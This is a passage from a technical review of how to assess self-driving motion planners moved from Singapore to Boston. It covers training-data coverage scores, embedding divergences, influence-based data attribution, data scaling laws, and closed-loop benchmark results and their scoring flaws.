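Most scenes match several patterns at once, so the method counts exact combinations. For a scene s, let c(s) be the number of training scenes that match the same set of patterns, and let n be the number that the assessor considers sufficient. Then

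$$\text{Competence}(s)=\text{Coverage}(s)\cdot\big(1-\text{Complexity}(s)\big)\qquad \text{Coverage}(s)=\frac{\min(n,\,c(s))}{n}$$

The coverage term adapts the capped tag count of De Gelder and colleagues from test scenarios to training data. Complexity is the average of three components, each rescaled so that the lowest value in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The first component is the number of different kinds of element in the scene, and the second is the number of traffic cones, barriers and other loose objects. The third concerns the m other road users. Before rescaling it is

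$$c_3'=v_{ego}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\tfrac12 e^{-|x_j|}+\tfrac12 e^{-|z_j|}\right)\ln\left(1+e^{k_j}\right)$$

where v is the ego vehicle's speed, x and z are the distances to road user j along and across the road, and k is a constant for the type of road user.

The most complex combination in both cities, an intersection with one vehicle ahead and another behind, occurs 1,518 times in the Singapore data. If n is 2,000, slightly below the average count per combination in Singapore, this combination's coverage is 1,518/2,000 ≈ 0.76. Its score is 0.76 × (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.34 if we use the highest complexity any scene reached, about 0.55. A hypothetical quiet roundabout with c = 100 and a complexity of 0.2 would score 0.05 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.04.

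By these numbers the planner is far more competent at the busy intersection. With n = 100, however, both scenes have full coverage, and the busy intersection scores lower, at 0.45 against 0.80. Braat and colleagues set n to the mean of the counts over all combinations. This spreads the coverage values between 0 and 1, but it is unrelated to how much training data a network needs. If an operator recorded twice as much of the same driving, every count and the mean would double, so the scores would stay the same.

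### The Singapore planner in Boston

For the test, Braat and colleagues used Autobot, a network design for predicting how road users move. They trained it on the Singapore recordings until its error on held-out data stopped falling, which took 68 passes through the training data. They then compared its trajectories with those of human drivers in Boston, and computed the competence score of each Boston scene from the Singapore counts.

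| Error measure | Correlation with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (end point more than 2 m off) | −0.103 | 0.0012 |
| Average distance from the driven path | −0.092 | 0.0035 |
| Final distance, adjusted for the planner's confidence | −0.090 | 0.0046 |
| Final distance from the driven path | −0.087 | 0.0059 |

The correlations are in the hoped-for direction, with errors falling as the score rises, but they are disappointingly small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, which here is about 1%. For two yes/no variables that each split evenly, a correlation of 0.1 would mean 55 errors per hundred low-scoring scenes and 45 per hundred high-scoring ones. An assessor could not decide much from a difference that small.

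The low p-values mean only that a correlation of exactly zero is unlikely. The paper does not state how many scenes the test used, but the correlations and p-values together imply roughly 1,000, assuming a standard significance test. With that many scenes, the 95% interval for the miss-rate correlation runs from about −0.16 to −0.04, and even a correlation of −0.16 would leave 97% of the variation unexplained. If many of the scenes came from the same drives, the true uncertainty is larger.

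Speed might account for part of this weak relation. A faster vehicle covers more ground in the same time, so its plan can end up further from the recorded path. Speed also raises the complexity term, which lowers the score. Repeating the analysis within narrow speed bands would show how much of the relation remains.

All four measures are open-loop, with the weaknesses that implies. The three with "min" in their names, such as minADE, are also lenient, because "min" conventionally means that only the best of several proposed trajectories counts, even though a vehicle can drive only one.

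### Why the score predicts so little

Braat and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a low score means the output is unpredictable, not necessarily wrong. In one low-scoring example, the planner correctly stays put behind a stationary vehicle. This may also be why the miss rate rises from the lowest band of scores to the middle one before it falls. The second is that the graph or the nine patterns may leave out things that affect performance.

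The second explanation seems more important for Boston. None of the nine patterns distinguishes a left turn from a right turn, or driving on the left from driving on the right. A left turn across oncoming traffic in Boston therefore counts as "on an intersection". That pattern has 114,956 examples from Singapore, but none of them shows that turn in right-hand traffic. The graph stores the turn type of each connector, so an assessor could add a query for left turns with an oncoming vehicle. For this planner, that query would find no examples, which is more useful to the assessor than any of the scores.

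The complexity term also has faults. If its distances are in metres, a road user 5 metres away in both directions has a weight of 0.007 out of a possible 1, and an oncoming car 40 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side has a weight of 0.015. But a car 40 metres ahead in exactly the same line as the ego vehicle has a weight of 0.5, because the formula adds its two halves together. The speed factor also makes the whole term zero when the ego vehicle has stopped in the junction to wait for a gap, however much traffic is coming.

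A snapshot also leaves out how the situation is developing. Each pattern stores speeds, but not that the oncoming driver has begun to brake or that the cyclist behind is about to overtake. The rescaling also makes the patterns depend on outliers, so one scene with very many traffic cones pushes the second component of nearly all other scenes towards zero.

Finally, multiplying by (1 − complexity) caps the score, however much training data there is. A scene with a complexity of 0.55 can't score above 0.45. Braat and colleagues note that a scene of complexity 1 always scores zero, and plan to change the formula so that high coverage can still produce high competence. They also intend to add objects, relations and patterns to the graph, and to extend it from single scenes to whole scenarios.

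The experiment supports using the method to describe a dataset in terms that a person can check. For example, Boston's most complex combination makes up 3.5% of the Boston scenes and 0.8% of the Singapore ones, and an assessor can act on such a difference without any score. The experiment does not support the paper's stronger conclusion that the method is a valuable tool for predicting whether a planner's output is trustworthy.

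An audit can also count single elements instead of exact combinations. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) rates the rarity of an element by how few images contain it. It uses a measure from text search whose basic form is the logarithm of (all images ÷ images with the element). For the Singapore counts, this would give 6.4 for "on a roundabout" and 0.4 for "on an intersection". The method still works when a combination has never occurred, but it overlooks unusual combinations of common elements, such as a left turn in right-hand traffic.

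### Distance and density in a learned space

The alternative to hand-written patterns is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a network computes for each scene so that similar scenes get similar numbers. The distance from a new scene to its nearest neighbours in the training set then measures how unfamiliar the scene is, without anyone having to write a query for each kind of novelty.

*AXE* (2026), a technical report on an entry to a closed-loop driving challenge, uses such distances to select new training scenes. In its example, the five nearest neighbours of a scene lay at distances of 0.08 to 0.12 and had similar road layouts, path curvature and numbers of objects. Randomly chosen scenes lay at 0.36 to 1.01. Looking at examples in this way provides evidence that close scenes resemble each other, but it does not show whether planners make more errors in distant scenes.

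The best evidence on that question concerns whole datasets. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, trained one embedding network on 24 collections of recorded traffic and pedestrian movement. They summarised each collection by a bell-shaped (Gaussian) density in a space of 32 dimensions, with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ that describes the spread. To compare the evaluation data e with the training data t, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two such densities in L dimensions is

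$$D_{KL}(e\,\|\,t)=\tfrac12\left[\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_t^{-1}\Sigma_e)+(\mu_t-\mu_e)^{\top}\Sigma_t^{-1}(\mu_t-\mu_e)-L+\ln\frac{\det\Sigma_t}{\det\Sigma_e}\right]$$

The second term is the distance between the two centres, measured in units of the training data's spread. The divergence also depends on which dataset is used for training. With a single dimension and equal means, training data with a spread of 1 and evaluation data with a spread of 3 give a divergence of 2.9. Swapping the two gives 0.65, because going from varied training data to narrow evaluation data is less risky for a planner than the reverse. The real collections show the same asymmetry. The divergence of nuScenes, a collection from the United States and Singapore, from Waymo's much larger set was 358, while the divergence of Waymo's set from nuScenes was 36,602.

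Westny and colleagues then trained a motion predictor on each collection and tested it on the other 23, giving 552 pairs. The rank correlation between divergence and error was 0.81. Simpler distances correlated less strongly with error, at 0.47 for the distance between the centres and 0.41 for a comparison that assumes no particular shape for the density. The ratio of average speeds alone reached 0.62, which gives some support to the suspicion about speed in the Boston test.

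Averaging over a whole collection removes most of the chance variation between scenes, so the correlation of 0.81 does not mean that embeddings are eight times as good as the competence score. Also, 190 of the 552 pairs combine one of five pedestrian-only collections with a traffic collection, and a predictor trained on pedestrians can be expected to do badly on cars. For a move from Singapore to Boston, the relevant figure would be the correlation among urban traffic collections alone. The errors are again open-loop, and the study concerns prediction rather than planning.

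An embedding may also discard the difference that matters. For example, a network can learn to group scenes by speed and density and ignore which side of the road people drive on. The assessor can test for this by mirroring the Singapore recordings left to right and recomputing their divergence from Boston. If the divergence barely changes, the embedding is no use for the left-turn question.

### Tracing behaviour back to training examples

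Counts and distances describe the data and leave the planner out. *Data attribution* asks how the planner would behave if a given training example had been missing or had counted for more. The direct way to find out is to remove the example and retrain, which nobody can afford for millions of examples. Influence functions estimate the answer from the finished network:

$$I_{ij}=-\,g_j^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

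Here g_i is the gradient of the loss on training example i, the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest. The vector g_j is the corresponding gradient for test scene j, and H describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. If the two gradients point the same way after the correction for curvature, I is negative, and giving example i more weight should reduce the error in scene j.

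In *PAD*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied this to planners that drive from camera images. They approximated H and reduced the dimension of the gradients by random projection to make the calculation practical. They also weighted the scenes by how well the planner had performed in them. An example gets a high value if training on it moves the network towards how it behaves in its better scenes and away from how it behaves in its worse ones.

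To check the values, the researchers sorted 208,413 synthetic driving examples by value into five equal groups, then removed one group at a time and retrained the planner. Trained on all the examples, the planner scored 84.3 on EPDMS, a composite driving score out of 100. Removing each of the two lowest-valued groups raised the score, by 0.7 and 1.4 points, and removing the highest-valued group lowered it by 1.3. The values therefore correctly predicted whether removing these groups would raise or lower the score, and some of the data made the planner worse. However, each group contained over 41,000 examples, so the check does not establish that the value of any single example is right.

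Xu and colleagues also computed the values separately for three different planner designs. The rank correlations between planners were 0.03 to 0.11. Their top quarters overlapped by 0.146 to 0.155, measured as a share of all examples in either quarter, compared with 0.143 for two quarters picked at random. They conclude that the value of an example depends on the planner that learns from it. Noise in the individual values would also produce these results, and comparing two training runs of one planner would help to separate the two explanations. Either way, an assessor should not apply a data audit of one planner to another, even when both trained on the same recordings.

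The paper also criticizes complexity measures, because a difficult example can be redundant or teach the wrong thing, and an ordinary one can correct a serious weakness. Training a planner on many complex junctions therefore doesn't guarantee that it will handle junctions competently.

The usefulness of an attribution also depends on which error it explains. *CUPID* (2025), which studies robots that learn from demonstrations, argues that imitation loss does not always reflect how well a robot performs in closed loop. It therefore estimates how the policy's expected return, the total reward it can expect when it acts, would change if a demonstration were given more or less weight. If a planner fails the Boston left turn, an assessor would want to find the recordings that contributed to the failure, rather than those that only moved the plan a few centimetres away from a human driver's path.

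A planner trained by reinforcement learning learns from whatever it encounters during training, not from a fixed set of recordings, so an assessor can audit its training data only if the developer logged it. *D'BEAST* (2026) uses a complete log to replay the training exactly, leaving out either a whole learning step or only the penalty for an event such as a collision, to find which bad experiences shaped a later decision. An assessor who wants such a log has to request it before training starts.

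### How many examples are enough

Judging whether a scenario type has enough training examples requires a threshold, and the mean count is an arbitrary one. Learning curves, which plot error against the amount of training data, are a better basis for choosing it. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) sorted some 30,000 hours of driving into 23 scenario types and picked two on which their planner did badly. They doubled the examples of these two types while keeping the total amount of data constant, and the open-loop error on them fell by 10% to 17%. Quadrupling the examples reduced it by 23% to 33%.

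The general curve, in which error falls with the amount of data to the power −0.188, predicts that doubling the entire dataset would lower error by 12%. A few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen examples therefore reduced error for those two types about as much as doubling the two million examples would have reduced it on average. This gives an assessor reason to ask how many training examples cover each competence and to give little weight to total hours.

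On a curve of this kind, each doubling of the data brings the same percentage improvement, so there is no natural point at which the data is sufficient, and a threshold has to come from a target error. Other curves flatten out. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) models the gain from adding c examples of one kind as a(1 − e^(−c/τ)), where a is the largest possible gain and τ sets how soon the gain levels off. The table compares this curve (with a = 1 and an assumed τ of 667) to the straight line in the competence score.

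| Examples | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage with n = 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Saturating curve | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

If learning follows the curve, the straight line undervalues the first few hundred examples. Dimlioglu and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each of the four nuPlan cities. Clips from Boston and Singapore raised the score most at first, clips from Pittsburgh raised it more than either when more clips were added, and clips from Las Vegas raised it least. The score was measured over a mixed test set, so these gains do not show that Singapore clips help in Boston.

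The curves also depend on the manoeuvre and on the network. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trained an NVIDIA planner on 16 to 8,192 hours of data. Over that range, the fitted error fell by about 42% for lane keeping and 30% for lane changes. The lane-change curve levels off at 64% of its starting error, however much data of the same kind is added. Lane changes made up 3% of the data, against 92% for lane keeping. A larger network matched the smaller one's best lane-change error with 78% less data, so a value of n that suits one network can be several times too high for another.

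Developers may use such curves to promise that a weakness will disappear with more data. Naumann and colleagues tested this kind of prediction by fitting curves to results from up to 2,048 hours of data and extrapolating. The curve for turns predicted that 2,789 hours would reduce the error to a level that actually took 8,192 hours.

More seriously, open-loop gains may not carry over to driving. In two simulated highway scenarios, the NVIDIA planner's average distance before leaving the drivable area stopped improving at around 1 kilometre, after 256 hours of training data. The closed-loop safety gains that Zheng and colleagues measured also slowed early, and in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) an imitation-trained planner stopped improving after about 20,000 scenes. By contrast, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that closed-loop failures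 kept falling as training compute grew. But it counts a scenario as failed if the planner collides or makes much more or much less progress than the human driver did. That definition directly rewards imitation, which may explain part of the disagreement. An assessor who sets n from a learning curve should require one that plots closed-loop failures.

### When the developer keeps the data

Outside assessors seldom get the recordings, because the data is valuable and shows many identifiable people. Most of these methods still work if the developer runs them and shares the results.

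| Request | What it can reveal | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Counts for the assessor's own queries, with a random sample of matching clips to view on site | Listed competences with few or no examples | Mislabelled clips inflate the counts |
| Mean and covariance of the embeddings (560 numbers in 32 dimensions) | How far the new city as a whole lies from the training data | Does not identify the missing competence |
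| The most influential recordings for failures that the assessor selects | What the planner learned the failure from | The developer controls the data, the code and the network |
| Closed-loop failures per competence after training on a quarter, half and all of the data | Whether more data would still help | Costs two extra training runs |

The first request takes the least work and is probably the most informative. For the Boston proposal, it would reveal the missing left turns within a day.

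If the developer refuses every request, the assessor can still relate the planner's errors to features of the new domain. In one case study, *X4Val* (2026) estimates an imitation-trained planner's error in Germany, treated as a new country with only limited testing. It describes each scenario by 768 numbers from a general-purpose image network, plus the vehicle's velocity and acceleration. In the usual calculation for this kind of estimate, a model learns to predict the error from these features. If it predicts an average error of 1.2 metres over 10,000 untested Boston scenes, and the real error in 200 tested scenes averages 0.3 metres higher than predicted, the corrected estimate is 1.5 metres. This doesn't require the training data, but it again gives only an average, so the assessor would have to repeat the calculation for left turns alone to learn about the planner's error on them.

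## Scoring the planner in closed loop

Most of the training-data studies measured open-loop error. To find out whether the planner can drive, the assessor has to put it in control of a vehicle, at first in a simulator, and score its driving. The choice of scenarios, traffic and scoring formula can change that score by tens of points.

### Open-loop error and driving

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues built a small network called PDM-Open. Its only inputs are the centre line of the lane to follow and the ego vehicle's recent motion, so it has no information about any other road user. It still got the best open-loop score of all the planners they compared on nuPlan, but it drove badly once the simulator executed its plans.

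| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules, learned correction) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

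All scores run from 0 to 100. The open-loop score compares eight seconds of planned motion with what the human driver did. On an ordinary road, the lane and current speed predict most of the driver's motion. In closed loop, PDM-Open's small errors feed into its next plan, and in one example the vehicle drifts off the road.

A planner's open-loop score can double without any change in how the vehicle drives. PDM-Hybrid adds a learned correction to PDM-Closed's plans, but only beyond the first two seconds. The simulator's controller uses only those first two seconds, so the vehicle drives exactly as before, while the open-loop score rises from 42 to 84.

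Closed-loop scores can also mislead. In the last row, the score for the human's recorded path drops from 94 to 80 when the other cars react instead of replaying the recording, because the human was responding to cars that now move differently. So PDM-Closed's 92 in reactive traffic doesn't mean it drives better than a person.

These results are from 2023, and learned planners have improved a lot since, but open-loop scoring is still in use. For example, *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle et al., 2026) compares two planners in highway work zones by how far their plans are from the recorded path and how often they overlap an obstacle.

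The closest published evidence for the Boston proposal is an experiment in *Towards learning-based planning*. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) trained Urban Driver only on Las Vegas recordings and tested it in all four nuPlan cities. In Boston its open-loop score fell from 0.91 to 0.57, but its reactive closed-loop score fell only from 0.57 to 0.50. In Singapore the closed-loop score was 0.18, which they attribute to left-hand traffic. That can't be the whole explanation, because the planner scored only 0.32 in Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps right. Still, an assessor should expect a Singapore-trained planner to lose much more of its score in Boston than one trained in another American city.

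### How PDM-Closed works

PDM-Closed is the standard rule-based planner for comparison with learned planners. If a learned planner can't beat it on a test set, either the planner is weak or the test set doesn't require anything that learning would add.

It builds on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 for following the car ahead:

$$\text{acceleration}=a\,\big(1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^{2}\big)$$

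Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the desired gap. The maximum acceleration a and the exponent δ are settings. With a = 1 m/s², δ = 4, v = 10 m/s, v₀ = 15 m/s and s* = 20 m, a vehicle 30 metres behind the next car accelerates at 0.36 m/s². At 15 metres it brakes at about 1 m/s². The formula controls only the speed, and the vehicle steers along the centre line of its lane.

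PDM-Closed searches the map for a sequence of lanes that follows the route. It predicts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction. It makes 15 proposals by running IDM with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, along each of three lines: the centre of the lane, one metre to the left and one metre to the right. It simulates four seconds of each proposal with a model of the controller and the vehicle, and scores the outcomes for safety, progress and comfort. It executes the best proposal unless that would lead to a collision within two seconds, in which case it brakes hard.

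Each part contributes a little. On Val14, the score in reactive traffic falls from 92 to 89 without the sideways offsets, to 88 without the range of speeds and to 86 without the predictions.

The score of 92 may overstate PDM-Closed's competence. The planner cannot change lanes. It chooses manoeuvres using an internal scoring function that closely resembles the nuPlan metric used to grade them. The reactive cars also follow IDM, which Karnchanachari and colleagues concede may give an IDM-based planner an unfair advantage. The simulator also supplies the exact position of every road user, a point that *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) makes about nuPlan's rule-based and hybrid planners generally.

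### What the nuPlan score rewards

nuPlan scores each 15-second scenario with four multipliers and a weighted average:

$$\text{score}=m_{\text{collision}}\,m_{\text{road}}\,m_{\text{progress}}\,m_{\text{direction}}\times\frac{5\,s_{\text{TTC}}+5\,s_{\text{route}}+4\,s_{\text{speed}}+2\,s_{\text{comfort}}}{16}$$

The multipliers are for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, making some progress and driving in the right direction. Each is 1 if there is no violation and 0 after a serious one, and the collision and direction multipliers can also be 0.5. The average includes time to collision (TTC), distance covered along the human's route, compliance with the speed limit and comfort, each scored between 0 and 1. The planner's result is its mean score over all scenarios.

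Suppose the human driver went round the double-parked van in Boston. One planner waits for the oncoming car, brakes a little hard, then passes the van through the opposing lane. It covers 90% of the human's distance and loses its comfort points, so its average is (5 + 4.5 + 4 + 0)/16 = 0.84. If driving in the opposing lane halves the direction multiplier, its score is 0.42. A second planner stops behind the van and never passes. If it has covered 40% of the human's distance by then, enough to count as making progress, it scores (5 + 2 + 4 + 2)/16 = 0.81.

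So the planner that lacks the competence gets nearly twice the score of the one that has it. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fault in work zones, where nuPlan's checks penalise entering a closed or oncoming lane even if cones or a flagger make it the only legal path.

A third planner that pulls out and hits the oncoming car scores 0, but a single crash has little effect on the average over many scenarios. One crash in a hundred otherwise perfect scenarios lowers the mean by one point, as much as uncomfortable driving in eight of them. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) reports Val14 results for two planners. One has the better collision score (94.0 against 93.0) and the better time-to-collision score, but it gets the lower total (81.4 against 82.7) because it makes less progress.

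### Easy scenarios and familiar traffic

Val14, the split that most nuPlan papers report, consists of 1,118 scenarios, with up to 100 from each of 14 types, selected by Dauner and colleagues. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) argue that it hardly tests interaction, since PDM-Closed needs only 15 lane-following proposals and a collision check to beat the learned planners CaRL, PlanTF and DTPP.

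Their alternative, BehaviorBench, has two sets of 1,000 scenarios from Waymo's public recordings. They drew one set at random and selected the other for interaction, using measures such as the number of other road users whose paths cross the ego vehicle's and how long the time to collision stays below three seconds. A planner scores zero in a scenario if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, so the scores are not comparable with nuPlan's.

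Distelzweig and colleagues compared PDM-Closed with a planner they trained by self-play. Against IDM traffic, PDM-Closed scores higher on the random set, 63.67 to 58.77, but lower on the interactive set, 23.99 to 46.69. Each planner leads on the same set with all eight kinds of traffic they tried, so here the choice of scenarios alone determines which planner looks better.

PDM-Closed's score collapses partly because the planner cannot change lanes. The selection halves a scenario's interaction score if reaching the goal requires neither a lane change nor a turn, so the interactive set favours lane changes. PDM-Closed's score of 23.99 therefore reflects both the missing manoeuvre and any weakness in negotiating with other drivers, which an assessor would need to measure separately.

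The traffic model also changes the scores. The table gives results on the interactive set. SMART, a network trained to imitate recorded traffic, serves as both a planner and a traffic model.

| Traffic | PDM-Closed | Self-play planner | SMART as planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play planner | 29.06 | 59.53 | 33.29 |
| Aggressive | 33.98 | 58.44 | 34.86 |
| SMART | 30.43 | 48.50 | 36.20 |
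| IDM | 23.99 | 46.69 | 27.72 |
| Cautious | 16.54 | 44.34 | 21.49 |
| Replayed recordings | 20.60 | 38.81 | 37.65 |

The self-play planner does best among copies of itself, where it leads SMART by 26 points, and worst among replayed human drivers, where it leads by one point. Some of that loss is an artefact of replay, because replayed drivers don't react to the planner, but the planner still loses 13 points among IDM cars, which do react.

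Over 100 billion simulated training steps, the planner's collision rate stayed near zero against copies of itself but was about ten times higher against IDM, with no steady improvement. This gap reflects the private-convention problem of self-play. A developer who tests such a planner only in the traffic it trained with will report an excellent collision rate and miss the problem.

Cautious traffic is harder than aggressive traffic for all three planners, which is perhaps surprising. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that hesitant cars block the way, which reveals when a planner cannot negotiate. The aggressive and cautious drivers also come from self-play, with different rewards, so they are not fully independent of the self-play planner.

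Imitation-trained planners show a related weakness on nuPlan. Diffusion Planner, a widely used learned baseline, falls from 89.87 in replayed traffic to 82.80 in reactive traffic on Val14, while PDM-Closed loses less than a point. *DriveMLP* (2026) hypothesizes that imitation planners learn correlations between other cars' positions and the right action, which hold only while those cars follow the recording. Such a correlation would be a shortcut, because the planner would be relying on a cue that is not the reason for the action. Finding shortcuts requires different tests, such as Fail2Drive's.

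### Work zones, parked cars and jaywalkers

The evidence so far is mixed on whether learned planners do well where lane following is not enough, as they should if they are better at handling complexity. The evidence from work zones suggests they do not. Ghosh and colleagues reconstructed work zones in 17 American cities from dashcam videos and ran planners through 2,201 of them in nuPlan's simulator. None of the planners had trained on these scenes.

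| Planner | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PlanTF (learned) | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| Pluto (learned part only) | 32.7 | 40.3 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 53.0 | 53.7 |
| Pluto (with rule-based safety check) | 57.5 | 59.7 |

The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, led the purely learned ones by 20 to 35 points in replayed traffic and by 13 to 36 in reactive traffic. Diffusion Planner collided in 52% of the replayed scenes. PDM-Closed also scored poorly, at 53. It seldom collides but often gets stuck, because it cannot change lanes when its own is closed.

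Removing all moving traffic raised PDM-Closed's score by only three points and barely changed the scores of two of the three learned planners, so the main difficulty is the layout. Training on work zones from more cities may help, since Ghosh and colleagues found that this raised PlanTF's score, even on cities it had not seen.

PDM-Closed leads the best learned planner by 20 points, but the lead shrinks to 14 without a rule they added, which counts as drivable only the lanes that the human driver used. They also kept only scenes in which the human's path scored above 90. This may have excluded the strangest layouts, for the reason the double-parked van illustrates.

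interPlan tests eight kinds of difficult situation with ten hand-designed scenarios each, by adding obstacles and road users to nuPlan recordings. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, publish results for each kind. They compare PDM-Closed with FlowDrive\*, a learned planner with rule-based selection, and with a combination that executes whichever of the two plans scores better at each step.

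| Situation | PDM-Closed | FlowDrive\* | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking a parked vehicle | 9.19 | 26.63 | 26.85 |
| Construction zone | 18.12 | 17.85 | 17.85 |
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 53.63 | 78.42 | 86.16 |
| High traffic density | 61.72 | 38.62 | 63.02 |
| All eight kinds | 42.68 | 44.05 | 54.10 |

The two overall scores differ by 1.4 points, but FlowDrive\* is 25 points better with jaywalkers and 23 points worse in dense traffic. The top row is the main concern for Boston, because overtaking a parked vehicle is close to the double-parking case and none of the three planners scores above 27. However, each row has ten scenarios, so a single scenario can move a score by ten points.

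interPlan scores from different papers are not safe to compare. Le Large and colleagues give Diffusion Planner 24.71, while *G2DP* (2026) and *GRID-Planner* (2026) both give it 52.90. Those two in turn disagree about another planner, Flow Planner (61.82 and 54.83). Ghosh and colleagues list interPlan with 335 scenes instead of 80, so the papers may have used different subsets.

The road users in all these tests follow recordings, formulas or trained driving networks. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a vision-language model to act out written roles, such as a person moving traffic cones. Its SemanticPlan benchmark has more than 230 scenarios. On the collision-prone part, PDM-Hybrid scores highest at 0.651 out of 1, followed by PDM-Closed at 0.644 and Pluto at 0.616. The other learned planners score below 0.4. Diffusion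 Planner makes more progress than PDM-Closed (0.935 against 0.855) but has a much lower safety score (0.425 against 0.767). To save computing time, Gu and colleagues recorded the role-played behavior once and replayed it for every planner, so pedestrians in this part don't respond to the vehicle.

### The best learned planners

GIGAFLOW, which Apple researchers trained purely by self-play, is the one clear exception to rule-based planners beating learned ones. In Le Large and colleagues' comparison, it scores 93.8 on Val14 in reactive traffic, against 92.12 for the rule-based PDM-Closed. It never saw a nuPlan recording or trained against nuPlan's IDM cars. Its result also goes against the finding that self-play planners fail outside the kind of traffic they trained in. Distelzweig and colleagues' self-play planner, for example, scores only 67.24 on the same test.

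Their explanation is that GIGAFLOW's training was varied. Each simulated driver had a different mix of rewards, over 1.6 billion kilometres, so GIGAFLOW practised against many driving styles. If they are right, an assessor learns little from knowing that a planner was trained by self-play, and would need to ask the developer how varied the training traffic was. GIGAFLOW's code is closed and the comparison has no interPlan score for it, so its performance in unusual situations is an open question.

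The learned planner *ExecDiffuser* (2026) averages 85.62 over six nuPlan settings, ahead of PDM-Closed's 84.49, but the lead depends on the choice of settings. In reactive traffic on Val14, the published differences imply a score of about 87.1 for ExecDiffuser, five points below PDM-Closed. Two of the six settings use Test14-hard, which puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage because the split's makers selected scenarios on which it had done badly. In replayed traffic, PDM-Closed drops 28 points from Val14 to Test14-hard, compared with 14 for Diffusion Planner.

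Hybrids currently lead on Val14. Le Large and colleagues' hybrid scores 94.18 in reactive traffic, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. They inspected its 16 at-fault collisions and judged ten unavoidable for any planner, for instance because the scenario starts just before a crash or contains a phantom object. The hybrid's lead over GIGAFLOW amounts to about four scenarios out of 1,118.

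The evidence doesn't support a general ranking of learned and rule-based planners. Rule-based planners outperform most learned planners in routine driving and all those tested in work zones. Self-play outperforms rule-based planning in BehaviorBench's interactive traffic, and GIGAFLOW also outperforms rule-based planners on Val14.

### Choices for the assessor

Val14 is useful for checking that a planner isn't broken and for comparing it with published results. It doesn't test fitness for Boston, because nuPlan leaves out night driving and heavy rain, and the Boston ODD includes night and rain up to 8 mm an hour. The assessor needs a scenario set built from the competence list, with a selection rule fixed before anyone sees results. Running PDM-Closed on that set takes little effort and is a good check on the scenarios. If PDM-Closed passes nearly everything in a category, that category tests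 little beyond lane following and braking.

Labels also need checking, because one category can cover different maneuvers. "Starting left turn" may include turns from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left and a left turn doesn't cross oncoming traffic, along with the turns of interest from Boston, which do cross it.

The planner should be tested in traffic driven by more than one model, not counting the model it trained with. A reasonable minimum is replayed recordings, IDM, an imitation-trained model such as SMART, and at least one unusually hesitant or pushy driver. Distelzweig and colleagues scored how closely each model's driving matches recorded human driving. SMART reached 0.74, IDM 0.67 and the self-play planner 0.64, while the recordings score 0.80. These scores are a reason to give SMART the most weight, but they don't establish that simulated results hold on the road. BehaviorBench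 has no traffic lights or stop signs yet, so a Boston assessor can't adopt it as is.

The same scenario can end differently each time it is run, because many learned planners start from random noise and some traffic models are random too. Gu and colleagues use three runs per scenario. A planner that fails one run in ten would still pass all three 73% of the time. Three runs are therefore enough for an average over many scenarios, but too few to show that a planner is reliable in any one of them. Small differences between averages are also weak evidence that one planner is better. PDM-Closed scores zero in 35 of Val14's 1,118 scenarios, and these alone make its mean uncertain by about one point either way. Comparing two planners scenario by scenario is more precise than comparing their means.

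The assessor should also run the planner with its rule-based safety layer switched off. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) leaves hybrid planners out of its comparison because their scores don't show how much the learned part contributes. When Le Large and colleagues removed their collision check, at-fault collisions rose from 16 to 40. A planner that relies on its safety layer this often needs the layer to be right. The layer assumes that everyone keeps their speed and direction, which is least reliable when an oncoming driver turns.

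The report should give results for each competence and show which traffic model produced the worst one. Assessors should use their own criteria instead of nuPlan's composite score, which would penalise passing the van. Suppose the Boston list has 12 competences with 100 scenarios each. Running each scenario three times with each of four traffic models takes 14,400 simulations of 15 seconds, or 60 hours of simulated driving, which is feasible. For the left turn across oncoming traffic, the report might then show that the planner passed 98% of simulations against IDM, 91% against SMART, 84% against pushy drivers and 70% against replayed recordings. The assessor would review the replay failures first, to separate the avoidable ones from artefacts of the replay.

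## Testing which cues the planner relies on

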